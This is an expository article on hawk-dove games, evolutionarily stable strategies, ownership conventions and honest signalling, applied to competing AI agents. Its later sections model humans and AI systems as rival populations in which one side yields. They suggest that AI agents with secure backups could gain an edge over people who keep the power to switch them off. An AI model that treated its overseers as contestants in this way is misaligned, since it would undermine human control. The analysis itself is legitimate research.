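# Game-theoretic models of conflict and cooperation between advanced AI agents

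## The hawk-dove game and the idea of a stable strategy

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Biologists founded its evolutionary branch in the early 1970s and first used it to explain how animals fight. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviors spread through a population and which persist once they are common. Researchers now apply the same models to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal and act without step-by-step instructions. Suppose many such agents compete for the same resources, such as computing time, customers or a place in a queue. Some press every claim, and others back off at the first resistance. The problem is to work out which of these behaviors will last.

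The usual starting point is the hawk-dove game, a model of a contest over a single prize. Explaining it requires first defining a few terms from ordinary game theory.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much an outcome is worth to a player. A strategy can be pure ("always attack") or mixed ("attack with probability 0.6").

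The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of two firms that share a market at the same price. Either one gains by undercutting the other, but once both have cut their prices, they still share the market and make less profit.

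Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and it can be bad for every player. Game theorists call an outcome efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse, and mutual defection is not efficient.

### A contest over a prize

The evolutionary theory began with the puzzle of why animals hold back in fights. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) pointed out in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that in many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Naturalists commonly explained such restraint by its benefit to the species, since a species whose members maimed each other would not survive long. Maynard Smith and Price thought this insufficient because natural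 selection works mainly on individuals, and an animal that fought without restraint among restrained rivals ought to win their mates and territories. To explain such widespread restraint, they needed to show how it benefited the individual.

The hawk-dove game reduces the problem to two strategies. John Maynard Smith, a British biologist, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he invented it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were everyday political words. Two contestants meet over a prize of value V. A Hawk attacks and fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays and gives way if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser's injury reduces its payoff by C. Two Doves settle without a fight, and each gets half the prize on average.

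*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) set out the payoffs in what is now the standard form. The table shows the payoffs to the strategy at the left, first in general terms and then for a prize of 6 and a loss of 10 from injury. These numbers are in the same ratio as the 60 and 100 that Maynard Smith and Price had used in a computer simulation.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
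|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 6 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 3 |

In biology, these payoffs measure reproductive success. Maynard Smith (1974) observed in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this removes a difficulty in studying human conflict, because it is hard to place money and death on one scale of human preference, whereas food, injury and lost time all affect an animal's number of offspring. The zero for a Dove that retreats is a baseline, so a payoff of −2 means that the contestant would have done better to retreat.

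Neither strategy can keep a population to itself. Among Doves, who earn 3 from each other, a lone Hawk earns 6. Among Hawks, who earn −2 from each other, a lone Dove earns 0. Each does best when it is rare, so the population should settle at the point where the two earn the same. Call the share of Hawks p. If contestants meet at random, the average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

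Subtracting the Dove's payoff from the Hawk's leaves (V − pC)/2, which is zero when

p = V/C.

With V = 6 and C = 10, the stable share of Hawks is 60%. A Hawk then earns 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, and a Dove earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Everyone averages 1.2 in this population, whereas each would get 3 if all of them shared. Somebody always gets the prize, so the whole shortfall of 1.8 comes from injuries. Hawks meet Hawks in 36% of contests, and each of those fights reduces its two participants' payoffs by an average of 5 apiece; 0.36 × 5 is 1.8. No single member can do better by changing strategy, since a Hawk that turns into a Dove still earns 1.2. "Stable" in this theory means only that no individual gains by deviating. Maynard Smith stated explicitly, in discussing contests of pure display, that the stable outcome differs from the one that would be best for the group.

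Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, noted that the share of Hawks multiplied by the injury cost always equals V, so Hawks become rarer in exact proportion as fights become more dangerous. If the injury cost rises from 10 to 60, the share of Hawks falls from 60% to 10%, and the average payoff, (V/2)(1 − V/C), rises from 1.2 to 2.7. More dangerous weapons therefore make this population more peaceful and better off on average, although the injured animals are hurt far worse.

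When C is greater than V, the game is also known as Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. It has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player stands firm and the other gives way; in the third, each stands firm with probability V/C. Doves remain in the population because the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize. If C were only 4, two Hawks would earn 1 each, the four payoffs would be 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the contest would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fighting would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and Hawks would take over entirely.

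### What makes a strategy stable

Maynard Smith and Price gave the idea of persistence a precise form. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to a player of strategy I against a player of strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

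The strict inequality applies because a rare newcomer meets almost nobody except residents. If it does worse against them than they do against each other, it dies out. If it does equally well, selection doesn't stop it, and its numbers may grow by chance until newcomers begin to meet one another. To keep them out, residents must then do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. This tie-breaking rule determines whether one of the most attractive strategies in the theory is stable.

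Hawk is not an ESS, because against Hawks a Dove earns 0 and a Hawk earns −2. Dove is not an ESS either, because against Doves a Hawk earns 6 and a Dove earns 3. The remaining candidate is the mixed strategy I, which plays Hawk with probability 0.6. Every strategy earns 1.2 against I, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether it is stable. If a rival J plays Hawk with some other probability q, the mixed strategy's advantage over J when both play against J is E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (C/2)(V/C − q)², or 5(0.6 − q)² in the example. This is positive whenever q differs from 0.6, so the mixed strategy is an ESS. Its advantage is 1.8 when J is pure Dove and 0.8 when J is pure Hawk.

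An ESS is always a best reply to itself, so two players who both use it are in Nash equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, because another strategy may do equally well against a Nash equilibrium strategy. To be an ESS, the equilibrium strategy must also do better against any such alternative than the alternative does against itself. The two concepts also differ in Chicken. A population cannot use the equilibria in which one side fights and the other yields unless its members can tell who is meant to do which. A visible difference between the contestants makes this possible by supporting a convention, such as "the one who was there first stays".

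"60% Hawks" can mean that every individual attacks in 60% of its contests, or that 60% of individuals always attack and the rest never do. For software, the first case would be a single randomising model running behind every agent, and the second would be a market in which 60% of the products are always aggressive. With two pure strategies, the average payoffs are the same in both cases. With more than two, this equivalence no longer holds, and Maynard Smith and Parker cautioned that the tie-breaking rule is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a mixture of fixed types to be stable, though it remains a good indicator.

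They warned that an ESS is stable only against a specified list of alternatives, so adding another strategy may change whether it is stable. A game can also have several stable strategies or none. If it has several, the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that every game with two pure strategies has an ESS, trivial cases aside, and then constructed one with three pure strategies and no ESS. When Maynard Smith simulated a population playing a game of that sort, the population cycled and never settled.

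### How the shares change over time

The definition of an ESS says nothing about how a population gets there, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* classes it as a static approach. The usual way to add movement is the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population that uses some strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff to that strategy − average payoff in the population).

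A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. For Hawks and Doves, the equation gives the rate of change of the Hawks' share, x, as x(1 − x) times the Hawks' payoff advantage over Doves. With V = 6 and C = 10, this is x(1 − x)(3 − 5x). The rate is positive when Hawks make up less than 60% of the population and negative when they make up more, so any population that contains both types moves towards 60% Hawks. The rate is also zero at 0% and 100%, but adding a single Hawk to the first population or a single Dove to the second is enough to upset those states.

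When a share x of the population plays Hawk, the average payoff is 3 − 5x². In a population of Doves with a handful of Hawks, the average starts close to 3. Hawks spread because they earn more than the average, and their spread lowers the average at every step until it reaches 1.2.

Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, reviewed the proof that every ESS is a resting point to which the replicator equation returns a population after a small disturbance. Searching only for ESSs would miss other resting points that also attract the population, as well as the regular cycles in which strategies' shares rise and fall forever in some games with four or more strategies.

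This account does not require the contestants to think. They need not know the payoffs, predict each other or even be aware of the contest; they carry a strategy, and successful strategies multiply. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) contrasted this with classical game theory, which assumes that players are rational, by writing that "natural selection replaces reason". The argument does not depend on reproduction either. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so that it repeats whatever brought a reward. Jansson notes that when many such learners interact, their combined behaviour approximates the replicator equation, with reward in place of offspring. This is the main link between animals and AI agents, and its strength depends on several further assumptions.

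### Retaliator

A Hawk always attacks, and a Dove always retreats when attacked. Maynard Smith and Price also considered strategies that respond differently, most importantly Retaliator, which behaves like a Dove until its opponent attacks and then fights back.

Their simulation included Retaliator, Hawk and three other strategies. Mouse never fought and ran from any attack, much like a Dove. Bully attacked, but fled if the opponent kept hitting back. Prober-Retaliator behaved like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tried an unprovoked attack and continued if it met no resistance. Contestants took turns to move, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A contestant scored 60 for winning and −100 for being seriously injured, with small deductions for scratches and a bonus of up to 20 for finishing quickly. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of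 the fifteen possible pairings.

Hawks did badly against other Hawks, averaging −19.5, while a Mouse facing Hawks averaged +19.5 by leaving early. A Hawk also averaged −18.1 against Retaliators, who averaged 29.0 against each other. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that restraint backed by retaliation could evolve through individual advantage alone, and they called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

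Retaliator does not quite meet their own definition of a stable strategy. A Mouse among Retaliators averages 29.0, the same as a Retaliator does, because nobody attacks and the Retaliators never fight back. The tie-breaking rule then applies, but it produces another tie, since Retaliators average 29.0 against Mice and Mice average 29.0 against each other. Retaliator is therefore only neutrally stable. No rare rival can do better, but Mice do equally well, so selection would not remove them.

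A smaller version of the game shows why this matters. Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, adds Retaliator to the ordinary hawk-dove table. With V = 6 and C = 10 the payoffs are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Retaliator** | −2 | 3 | 3 |

In a population of Retaliators everyone earns 3, the highest average this game allows. Doves earn 3 there too, so their share can grow by chance. If Doves make up a share d of the population and Retaliators the rest, a newly arrived Hawk earns 6d − 2(1 − d), which exceeds 3 once d passes 62.5%. Hawks then spread, because too few Retaliators remain to keep them out.

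Worse, the drift is not entirely random. The rows for Dove and Retaliator differ only in the encounter with a Hawk, where the Dove gets 0 and the Retaliator −2. Whenever a few Hawks are present, Doves therefore do slightly better than Retaliators, who get hurt in fights that benefit everyone. The mixture of 60% Hawks and 40% Doves does not have this weakness. A Retaliator that enters it earns 0 on average, against 1.2 for the residents, so the mixture remains an ESS in the enlarged game, while the peaceful population is only neutrally stable. A population can reach either state, depending on its starting shares. Jones ran the three-strategy game twice, with different starting shares. The run that began with equal thirds ended with one-third Hawks, two-thirds Doves and no Retaliators, and the other ended with 69% Retaliators, 31% Doves and no Hawks.

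Retaliation fares better in the original simulation because of the Bullies. A Retaliator averaged 57.1 against a Bully, and a Mouse only 19.5. Fighting back works against an attacker that runs away, so a supply of Bullies would keep the number of Mice down. The weakness remains, however. Schuster and colleagues analysed a simplified form of the five-strategy game, in one case with a prize of 6 and an injury worth −10. They found that random fluctuations could let Mice build up among the Retaliators until aggressive types were able to invade, after which the population might return to Retaliators and repeat the cycle. Maynard Smith and Price had calculated that once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator displaces Retaliator as the most common type. They thought that real populations would always contain some Mice, if only because fighting is too dangerous for young, old and sick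 animals.

The 1973 paper missed a second stable outcome. Maynard Smith and Parker credit Gale and Eaves, in 1975, with pointing out that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also an ESS for the same five strategies. With the simulation's payoffs, that mixture is about 58% Hawks, and its members earn roughly 20 each, compared with 29 among Retaliators. The weapons, prizes and risks are the same in both populations, so the difference comes only from their histories.

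## Differences between the contestants and who yields

The stable mixture of Hawks and Doves depends on the assumption that contestants are interchangeable. Real contestants usually differ in some way that both can see, such as which one arrived first, is bigger, or needs the prize more. Maynard Smith and Parker began with a difference that affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubted that any real difference is completely irrelevant, but they studied this case because, if an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, even a small real advantage may be enough to make the other side yield.

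### Bourgeois and its reverse

Suppose one contestant already holds the prize and the other wants to take it. Bourgeois is the strategy that fights as owner and yields as intruder. If each contestant is the owner in half of its contests, the payoffs in a population of Bourgeois, with V = 6 and C = 10, are:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | 6 | 0 | 3 |
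| **Hawk** | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Reverse of Bourgeois** | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |

In a population of Bourgeois players, every rival strategy earns less than Bourgeois does, so Bourgeois is an ESS without the tie-breaking rule. Its lead over Hawk is (C − V)/4, which is positive whenever the loss from an injury, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. Nobody fights and the average payoff is 3, as in the population of Retaliators, but here no harmless strategy can spread by drift and weaken the population's defence.

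Once contestants can see who the owner is, the mixture of 60% Hawks is no longer stable, because Bourgeois can also invade it. Bourgeois earns 1.2 against the mixture, as every strategy does, but it earns 3 against other Bourgeois players, while the mixture earns only 1.8 against them.

The reverse rule, under which the owner yields and the intruder fights, is equally stable, because swapping "owner" and "intruder" in the table leaves every average unchanged. In at least one species of spider, the occupant of a hiding place does leave when an intruder arrives. We can therefore predict from the payoffs that a visible difference will settle the contest, but not whether the owner or the intruder will win. That depends on which rule the population happened to reach first.

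Both rules depend on the threat of a damaging fight. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, note that animals in a population following either rule normally never show how they would fight. Selection then has little opportunity to keep fights damaging.

The mixed strategy also disappears when contestants differ in roles other than ownership. Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, presents a proof from 1980 that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, meaning that it prescribes one definite action in each role. The result holds even when contestants have incomplete information about each other's role.

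Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in a set of lecture notes, which the running example illustrates. Suppose everyone attacks with probability 0.6 in both roles, except for a newcomer who always attacks as owner but behaves like everyone else as intruder. The newcomer earns the usual 1.2 against residents, so the tie-breaking rule applies. When two newcomers meet, only one of them is the owner, and the other behaves as a resident would. Residents and newcomers therefore both average 0 against a newcomer, so the residents fail the tie-breaking rule and can't keep newcomers out. Once owners attack more than 60% of the time, intruders do better to yield.

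### Conventions as correlated equilibria

Ownership can determine who yields in the same way a traffic light does. The light assigns different actions to drivers who meet at a crossing, so they don't decide at random whether to stop. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. An outside event gives each player a recommendation, and no player gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs.

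*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that in Selten's model, when roles don't affect payoffs, the patterns of behavior that evolutionarily stable strategies can produce are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying a recommendation is strictly worse. The animals condition their behavior on some naturally occurring feature, which serves as the traffic light.

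Some of these patterns involve frequent fighting. Suppose both contestants sometimes believe they arrived first, and let h be the probability that a contestant who believes this faces another who does too. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 6 − 8h and yielding 3 − 3h, so attacking is better as long as h is below 0.6. The rule "fight if you think you were first" can therefore persist even when such mistakes are common. If h is just under 0.6, and those who think they came second always face an attacker, about 43% of contests end in a fight. The average payoff is then about 0.86, less than the 1.2 that the population would earn by ignoring ownership. This could happen to software agents that rely on separate clocks or records to decide who came first.

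### Unequal strength and unequal cost

Most visible differences affect the contest. Suppose the stronger side wins a fight with probability x. With V = 6 and C = 10, the stronger side earns 6x − 10(1 − x), or 16x − 10, from fighting a determined opponent. The weaker side earns 6 − 16x, which is negative whenever x is at least one half. The rule "the stronger fights, the weaker yields" is therefore always stable here.

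The opposite rule, under which the weaker contestant takes the prize and the stronger one retreats, can also be stable. Maynard Smith and Parker called it paradoxical. It is stable as long as x is below 62.5%. Above that figure, the rule is no longer stable because the stronger side gains by fighting even an opponent who is sure to fight back.

A population is unlikely to reach the paradoxical rule. If x = 0.6, members of a population that ignores strength and attacks 60% of the time receive an average payoff of 1.2. A newcomer that fights when stronger and yields when weaker averages 1.68, while one that does the opposite averages 0.72, so only the common-sense rule can spread. Maynard Smith and Parker proved the equivalent result for a waiting contest in which the prize is worth more to one side. When the difference between contestants matters, the theory therefore favours the common-sense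 convention, at least in a population that starts without one.

Strength, prize and cost combine in a single condition. A contestant that wins with probability x should fight even a certain fighter if

xV > (1 − x)C.

With even odds, this reduces to V > C, in which case fighting is better whatever the other side does. Suppose V is 6, and losing costs one side 4 and the other 10. The first side earns 1 by fighting a fighter and 6 by fighting a yielder, so it always fights. The second side would then get −2 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it yields. The first side always gets 6 and the second 0, and no convention can reverse this outcome.

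An AI agent that its operator can restore from a backup may appear to be in this position, since defeat doesn't end its existence, but whether it is depends on what C includes. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, defines the cost of fighting as the difference in expected future success between losing a fight and retreating. A backup reduces that difference by preserving the agent's program and memory. It doesn't recover the money and computing time spent on the fight, repair what the fight damaged, or restore other agents' trust. The winner may also control the hardware the loser needs to restart, or may delete the backup. At even odds and with a prize of 6, the agent is in the dominant position only if these remaining losses total less than 6.

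If both sides have backups, the advantage cancels out and both may be worse off. When the damage from defeat, C, is 10, a convention gives each side an average of 3. If backups lower C to 5, both always fight and average 0.5. The average returns to 3 only if defeat does no damage, because a fight then amounts to a coin toss. Partial protection is the worst case because it makes both sides abandon the convention and fight, but leaves most of the damage.

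Grafen described another way to reach the same position. When animals can breed only on a territory, and territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, an animal without one will probably never breed if everyone respects ownership. It has almost nothing to lose by fighting, so its C is close to zero, while V is high because a winner would keep the territory for a long time. Respect for ownership thus undermines the condition it depends on, V < C. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

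The effect arises from any rule that puts some contestants permanently on the losing side. Deferring to the larger adult is such a rule, since the smallest animal always loses. Deferring to the older animal avoids the effect, because the young who yield today can expect to win later and would risk that future by fighting. Ownership can still settle contests when the prize is short-lived. Speckled wood butterflies contest patches of sunlight that vanish within hours, and a butterfly without a patch will soon find one. For software agents competing for computing time, "first come, first served" resembles the butterflies' rule, whereas "the lower serial number goes first" creates permanent losers if capacity is scarce. Grafen concluded that Bourgeois can be stable only when no single contest matters very much to the contestants.

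These arguments treat each contest separately. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulates pairs of animals that meet repeatedly and can react to the previous round. In the simulations, sharing is stable only when fights do little harm and the two animals are similar in strength. In most other conditions, one animal becomes dominant and the other gives way. When fights do little harm, the game becomes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the threat of retaliation can sustain sharing. Two evenly matched agents whose backups limit the harm from fighting might therefore share if they expect to keep meeting, although they would fight in a single encounter.

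Hall and colleagues also studied animals that can learn their relative strength only by fighting. The most successful strategies fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. Maynard Smith and Parker had reached a similar result for a single contest fought in rounds, with a prize of 10 and losses that doubled from 1 in the first round to 16 in the fifth. If the stronger animal wins every round, the loser of the first round should leave. If it wins only 70% to 80% of rounds, an animal should hold out until it has lost the third round. If the animals are equally strong, they learn nothing from the rounds, and the stable population is again a mixture, in which 28% leave after losing the first round and 72% continue for four rounds.

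### Two separate populations

A difference between contestants can also be permanent and shared by a whole group. Suppose that members of group A meet only members of group B, as buyers meet only sellers. Let a and b be the shares of Hawks in the two groups. What a member of A gains by playing Hawk rather than Dove now depends only on b, and the replicator equation becomes

rate of change of a = a(1 − a)(3 − 5b)

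rate of change of b = b(1 − b)(3 − 5a).

Both rates are zero when each group has 60% Hawks, but this balance is unstable. If the share in A rises to 62%, Hawks in B earn 0.1 less than Doves, so their share falls. With fewer Hawks in B, Hawks in A earn more than Doves, so A's share rises further. This continues until A is all Hawks and B is all Doves. Near the balance point, the difference between the two shares grows in proportion to its own size. Under the replicator equation, the group that starts with more Hawks therefore ends up all Hawks, however small its lead.

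The final state is efficient because nobody fights, but one group gets 6 from every contest and the other gets 0. No member of the losing group can do better by switching to Hawk alone, because it would earn −2.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this prediction on students. In each of eight sessions, ten or twelve students played twenty two-minute periods, switching between Hawk and Dove at any time while their earnings changed on the screen. In half of the periods each student played against everyone else (one population), and in the other half only against the members of another group (two populations). The researchers never told them which arrangement applied. A full split would pay 15 to one side and 3 to the other, so the losing side had a strong reason to resist it. Play settled close to the predicted mixture with one population and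 moved clearly towards the unequal split with two.

The split may take time to appear. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds of each game, play stayed near the mixed point in 81% of two-group cases and came close to a full split in 14%.

Learning programs can split in the same way. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each possible move. Agents received a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a large penalty for colliding with each other or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step. In one layout the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right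 angles.

Although both layouts were symmetric, only one agent learned to give way. It stepped aside in the first layout and waited in the second, while the other agent learned to go straight to its goal. The agent that found the reward first became the aggressive one, which fits the two-population model, where a small early lead decides the outcome.

The evidence is thin, however. Reddi and Vinnicombe rank the rewards (going straight beats avoiding, which beats colliding) but don't give their values or report how many times they repeated the training. The stakes also differ from those of the standard game, where a Dove that yields to a Hawk gets nothing. Here, an agent that steps aside still reaches its goal a little later. There is also some doubt about whether the agents shared a network. An abstract that Reddi (2025) posted under the same title describes one network driving both agents,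 while the full paper gives each agent its own parameters. Separate networks would make this a case of two populations, but a single network would have had to learn a convention, using some difference such as the starting position to decide which copy yields.

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) extends the pattern to larger groups, using four sample populations of six learning agents each. Every agent came to dominate some of the others and to yield to the rest, and their levels of aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced ranks. Which agent got which rank looked completely arbitrary from one population to the next.

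### Humans and AI as the two sides

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the hawk-dove game to the future relationship between humans and AI. They predict a mixed equilibrium, with "neither cooperation nor competition dominating", which they think could lead to balanced coevolution rather than dominance by either side. If an AI system pursued its objectives without restraint, people would respond as Hawks by regulating or disconnecting it, while restraint on both sides would allow cooperation.

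They listed thirteen evolutionary models, chose three that were widely accepted and seemed relevant, and discussed each in words, without specifying payoffs or using equations or data. They concede that their selection of models is narrow, that they assume AI capabilities will grow predictably, and that they give little attention to culture and ethics. They also call for empirical studies.

The main difficulty remains despite these concessions. The mixed equilibrium applies to a single population whose members cannot tell each other apart, but humans and AI systems are two populations that usually can. With two distinguishable populations, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and the hawk-dove game predicts that one side will come to yield. Even if the mixture did persist, it would be a poor balance, since 36% of encounters in the running example would be fights.

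Their prediction can still hold in part, because people also compete with people and AI agents with AI agents. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, analysed two groups whose members meet both their own kind and the other. They found three possible regimes, which their laboratory experiment largely confirmed. With V = 6 and C = 10, the replicator equation puts the boundaries between these regimes at 50% and 60% of all contests being between the groups. Below 50%, the mixture of 60% Hawks is stable in both groups. Above 60%, one group becomes all Hawks and the other all Doves. Between the two boundaries, one group is all Hawks and the other still mixes. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) also describe this hybrid outcome for a wider class of games.

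This rescue works only if each individual treats everyone the same way. An AI agent that can recognise human opponents can follow one rule with them and another with other AI agents, and a person who can recognise AI agents can do the same. Contests between humans and AI agents, however rare, then form a separate two-population game.

The model doesn't determine which side would yield. If payoffs are equal, that depends on how aggressive each side is at the start. If they are unequal, the side that would lose less from defeat has the advantage. This could favour AI agents with secure backups, or people if they keep the power to switch the agents off. Each side could also yield in some areas and not others. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof mention mutual respect for domains as a possible outcome, and an ownership rule, under which each side keeps what it already controls, could produce it. That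 would be a real balance, reached through a convention rather than a mixture of strategies. By Grafen's argument, it would last only if each side held enough to have something to lose.

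## Signals of strength and resolve

An ownership rule works because both contestants can see who holds the prize, but strength and resolve are often hidden. An AI agent may know how much computing power it can draw on, or how large a loss its operator would accept, while its rival can only guess. A strong agent wants its rival to know it is strong, because a rival that expects to lose will retreat without a fight. But a weak agent also wants to appear strong, so the rival has reason to doubt any show of strength.

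### How a signal can separate the strong from the weak

Economists and biologists study this problem with signalling games. The sender has a hidden type, such as "strong" or "weak", and chooses whether to send a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and chooses a reply. In a separating equilibrium, each type behaves differently, so the receiver learns which type it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type.

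Suppose the receiver is a rival that can retreat or stay. If it retreats, a sender of either type gains 3, as in the running example, where a contestant gets the whole prize of 6 instead of sharing it. Sending the signal lowers a strong agent's payoff by 1 and a weak agent's by 4. If the rival retreats whenever it sees the signal, a strong agent gains 3 − 1 = 2 by sending it, and a weak agent would lose 1. Only strong agents signal, so the rival is right to retreat.

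A signal can separate strong agents from weak ones only if a rival's retreat is worth more than a strong agent gives up to send the signal, but less than a weak agent would have to give up. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives this condition for a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market model, in which the signal is worth sending for able workers but not for others. Under the same condition, there is also a pooling equilibrium in which no agent sends the signal because rivals would ignore it. Since rivals never see the signal, they have no reason to start taking it seriously.

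If the weak agent's cost of signaling falls to 2, bluffing earns it 1 against a rival that always believes the signal. Weak agents then signal too, and the signal no longer distinguishes them from strong ones. The outcome then depends on the share of agents that are strong. Suppose the rival gets −2 by staying against a strong agent, 3 by staying against a weak one, and 0 by retreating. If everyone signals and more than 60% of agents are strong, the rival still does better to retreat, so weak agents win along with strong ones.

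If only a third of agents are strong, signals can remain partly honest. Strong agents always signal, weak agents bluff a third of the time, and the rival retreats from two-thirds of signals. Strong agents then send 60% of signals, which leaves the rival indifferent between retreating and staying. A bluff wins 3 two-thirds of the time but always uses up 2, so weak agents are indifferent between bluffing and not signaling. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes such a "hybrid" equilibrium in courtship, where low-quality males send the high-quality signal only some of the time.

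In the hybrid equilibrium, the rival retreats with a probability equal to the weak agent's signalling cost divided by 3, so it retreats less often when that cost is lower. A strong agent's net gain from signalling is therefore the weak agent's cost minus its own, which is 2 − 1 = 1 here. If the two costs are equal, a strong agent gains nothing by signalling.

### The handicap principle and its correction

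In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail evolved because it is a burden. He argued that a male that survives with such a handicap must be of high quality, so females can trust the display. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this disputed hypothesis became textbook doctrine. The turning point was Grafen's 1990 mathematical model, in which males differ in quality and choose how large a signal to grow. Grafen found that honest signalling can evolve if enlarging the signal reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's, and concluded that Zahavi had been right.

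Penn and Számadó argue instead that males in the model invest in signals according to their resources, and that selection favours efficient investment over waste. The model also does not establish that honest senders must suffer heavy losses.

In the example above, the strong agent's cost of 1 does not deter weak agents from bluffing. Even if that cost fell to zero, or the display benefited the strong agent, signals would stay honest as long as bluffing cost a weak agent more than 3. High costs are also not enough to keep signals honest. If signalling cost both types 2.5, both would gain by signalling to a rival that believed them.

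Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the general result for signals that vary continuously. A sender of quality q uses its signal to ask for an amount z of some resource, which brings it a benefit B(z). The receiver would like to give this sender exactly ẑ. Signalling also changes the sender's fitness by an amount T, which must make asking for ẑ the sender's best choice. When benefits and costs add up, T must have the form

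T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

with ε positive. The term in (z − ẑ) cancels the gain from asking for slightly more, and the squared term makes the honest request a maximum. D(q) is what an honest sender actually pays, and it can take any value, including zero or a net benefit. Honesty thus depends on what it would cost to exaggerate, and honest signals may be cheap.

### Threats that cost nothing

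Signals of strength can be reliable because weak animals cannot produce them. *Game theory in biology* cites the roaring of red deer stags, which reflects their size or strength, as an established example. Resolve, or how much a contestant will risk for the prize, is harder to demonstrate. Early game theorists in biology argued that threats could not reveal it, because a poorly motivated animal could make the same threat and discourage its opponents just as well.

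The problem is worst for cheap talk, a message that doesn't affect the sender's payoff directly, binds nobody and may be false. A bluff is a signal of strength or resolve from an agent that lacks it. Some bluffs are cheap talk, but others lower the sender's payoff, as they did by 2 for the weak agents above. Bluffing works only while enough signals are true for receivers to respond. *Communication and Common Interest* argues that when lying is common, receivers have no reason to listen, and so senders have no reason to talk.

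Cheap talk can convey information when the parties' interests overlap enough. In Chicken they overlap in part, since both sides want to avoid a fight but each wants the other to yield. An agent that says it will yield is believable, because if it meant to stand firm, saying this would only encourage its rival to stand firm too. But every agent wants its rival to believe it will stand firm, so the rival learns nothing from that claim alone.

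A model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, summarised in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, shows how threats can stay honest even when they use no resources. Strong and weak animals can both make either a strong or a weak threat. A strong animal makes the strong threat and attacks an opponent that answers in kind. A weak animal that bluffs with the strong threat will therefore scare off other weak animals but provoke strong ones.

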